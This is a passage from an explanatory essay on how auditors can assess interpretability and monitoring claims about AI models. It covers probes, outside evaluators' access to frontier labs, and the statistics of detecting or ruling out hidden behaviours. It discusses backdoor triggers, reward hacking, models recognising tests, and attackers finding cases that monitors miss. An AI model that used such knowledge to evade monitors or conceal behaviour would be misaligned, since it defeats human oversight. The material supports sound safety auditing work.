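| Activations during rereading resemble those during writing | Assumed; the company could test this by recording activations as the model writes |
| The probe does better than guessing | Supported |
| The probe does better than the text classifier | Tested, unsupported |
| **Licensed** | Sorting finished replies to similar tasks by whether they identify a vulnerability |
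| **Conditionally licensed** | Flagging replies as the model writes them |
| **Not licensed** | Claiming that the activations reveal more than the text does |

The table shows that the company may not need a probe. But Li and colleagues' template has no specific entry for the false-positive and true-positive rates at the threshold in use, which should be required for an activation monitor.

The three-way grading also gives companies an incentive not to test a step. A company that tests a step and gets an inconclusive result must mark it unsupported, so no conclusion that depends on it is licensed, whereas a company that never tests the step can mark it assumed and get a conditional licence. Li and colleagues ask for a description of how each assumed step could be tested, which helps, but readers should still treat a conditionally licensed conclusion as unresolved.

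### What outside evaluators can see

An auditor can fill in such a statement only with enough access. Li and colleagues rank the material from closest to the model's computation to furthest from it: activations, the raw written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, and the explanation that users see. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit evaluator METR studied AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report describes access to each company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

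In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team that will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic says it is giving this access because it can't make all the relevant information public, since some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives more of the terms. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in a few categories, including customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

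The architecture exception could matter more for located mechanisms than for monitors. METR could report how often a monitor misses harmful cases without revealing how the model is built, but a report that traces a behaviour to particular components might have to reveal some of the architecture.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that access depends on the assessment and can include model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors.

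Goodfire is the only one of the four whose published task is specifically to analyse the model's internals. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The public may therefore learn less from Goodfire's assessment than from the other three.

Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviours such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff can read raw reasoning but don't have employee-level access. They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

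Critics told NPR that OpenAI's new safety programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher, objected in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow scopes and can't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

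### Internal readouts in system cards

Developers also publish their own evidence in system cards, the test reports released with a model. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the model's internals. That section covers the monitoring of training transcripts and signs that the model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write this down.

*White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card, describes how some of these readouts work. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b* of the same summary describes an automated system that regularly sampled training transcripts and used features for deception, cheating and awareness of being tested.

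Like probes, these readouts don't locate anything in the weights. But besides looking at correlations, Anthropic estimated which features affected the output and tried inhibiting the model's internal representations of being tested.

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes a newer kind of readout that doesn't need a label chosen in advance. It uses two models. The first turns an activation vector into a written description, the second tries to reconstruct the vector from that description alone, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The descriptions might reveal a concern that nobody had thought to build a probe for. But an accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the second model could learn to use details of the wording that mean something else to a human reader.

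*contributing to technical research in the ai safety end game*, a LessWrong post, points out that some of the methods used for Mythos Preview were so new that outsiders had had little time to test them. The later card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also has a section on the model's internals.

### "We would notice it"

An auditor can test this claim without locating a mechanism. The main evidence is the share of known harmful cases that the monitor catches at the threshold in use, together with its false-alarm rate. The auditor also has to check that the monitor runs wherever the model does, that someone responds to its alarms, and that the results still hold after an update.

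A perfect score on a small test leaves considerable uncertainty about a monitor's accuracy. In the professor study, the monitor gave correct verdicts in all 22 cases, so the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 85% to 100%. If a monitor catches all n cases in a random sample, the lower end of the 95% interval for its detection rate is 0.025^(1/n). Only 11 of the study's cases involved deference, which puts the lower end at about 72%, so the monitor could be missing more than a quarter of such cases. An auditor would need about 370 cases without a miss to raise the lower end to 99%.

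Even then, the result applies only to cases like those in the sample. An attacker will look for different ones, such as the disguised requests that the Gemini probes missed. Auditors therefore need people who try to defeat the monitor, with enough access to adapt their attempts to its responses.

One of the four questions in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether reasoning about subverting safeguards would be detectable. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, and describes probes that detect it. The probes could help a developer notice cheating during training, but an auditor would still need to measure how often they miss it in the developer's own model.

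### "We removed it"

The best check on this claim is the retraining test from the unlearning experiments, which compares the edited model with one that never learned the behaviour. Developers rarely have such a model, so an auditor may have to report only how much training it took to restore the behaviour.

Knowing where a change was made lets an auditor confirm that it is in the model file, but doesn't show whether the rest of the model can produce the same behaviour.

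A probe is more useful for showing that a removal failed than that it succeeded. If a probe can still recover a supposedly deleted fact from the activations, the edit has probably only hidden it. But if a probe trained before the edit detects nothing, the edit may only have changed the direction that encodes the fact. Training a new probe on the edited model is a better test, though it can still miss information that a simple probe can't decode.

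To do all this, an auditor needs the model from before and after the change and permission to train copies of it. Someone who can only send prompts can find that a removal failed but can't run the retraining test.

### "It is not there"

One example shows that a behaviour is present, but ordinary tests can't show that it is absent. If 10,000 randomly chosen requests produce no harmful behaviour, the auditor can be 95% confident that its rate on such requests is below about 0.03%. On a service with a million similar requests a day, that still allows up to about 300 cases a day.

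Random testing would be almost useless against the hidden switch that responds to one string of twelve characters. With 95 possible characters in each position, there are about 5 × 10²³ strings. Trying them all at a million a second would take about 17 billion years.

The choice of model and setting can also limit what tests show. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining only the final version before release is not enough, partly because serious risks can arise while a company uses a model internally. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Readouts of whether the model suspects it is being tested help an auditor judge how far to trust a good result, but they don't show what the model would have done without that suspicion.

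A readout covers only inputs someone has run, because activations exist only for those inputs. If a probe detects nothing, that is evidence that the behaviour is absent on those inputs, but only if the probe would have detected the behaviour had it occurred.

A search for mechanisms has an advantage in principle, because the model's file contains all the weights, including those that no test has activated. But the search can rule out a behaviour only if it covers every part and recognises what each part could do, alone or in combination. In the professor study, the model's answers clearly showed that it deferred to the professor, yet seven tests failed to isolate a mechanism. An auditor who took that failure as proof that the model did not defer would have been wrong.

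Auditors can support narrower claims. One of the four claims Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This concerns a finite record of past activity, so good logs and a tested monitor can provide evidence for it. They provide much weaker evidence of what the model would do on new inputs.

A developer can also give a graded judgement. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because it was more uncertain after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

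To find out how much a clean search is worth, an auditor could plant known behaviours in copies of the model and count how many the search finds. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a certain hidden behaviour, and the search finds 60% of planted ones and never raises a false alarm. After a clean search, the chance that the behaviour is present is

0.10 × 0.40 / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) = 0.04 / 0.94

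or about 4%. Behaviours that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones. If the search would find only 30% of them, the same clean result leaves a chance of about 7%.
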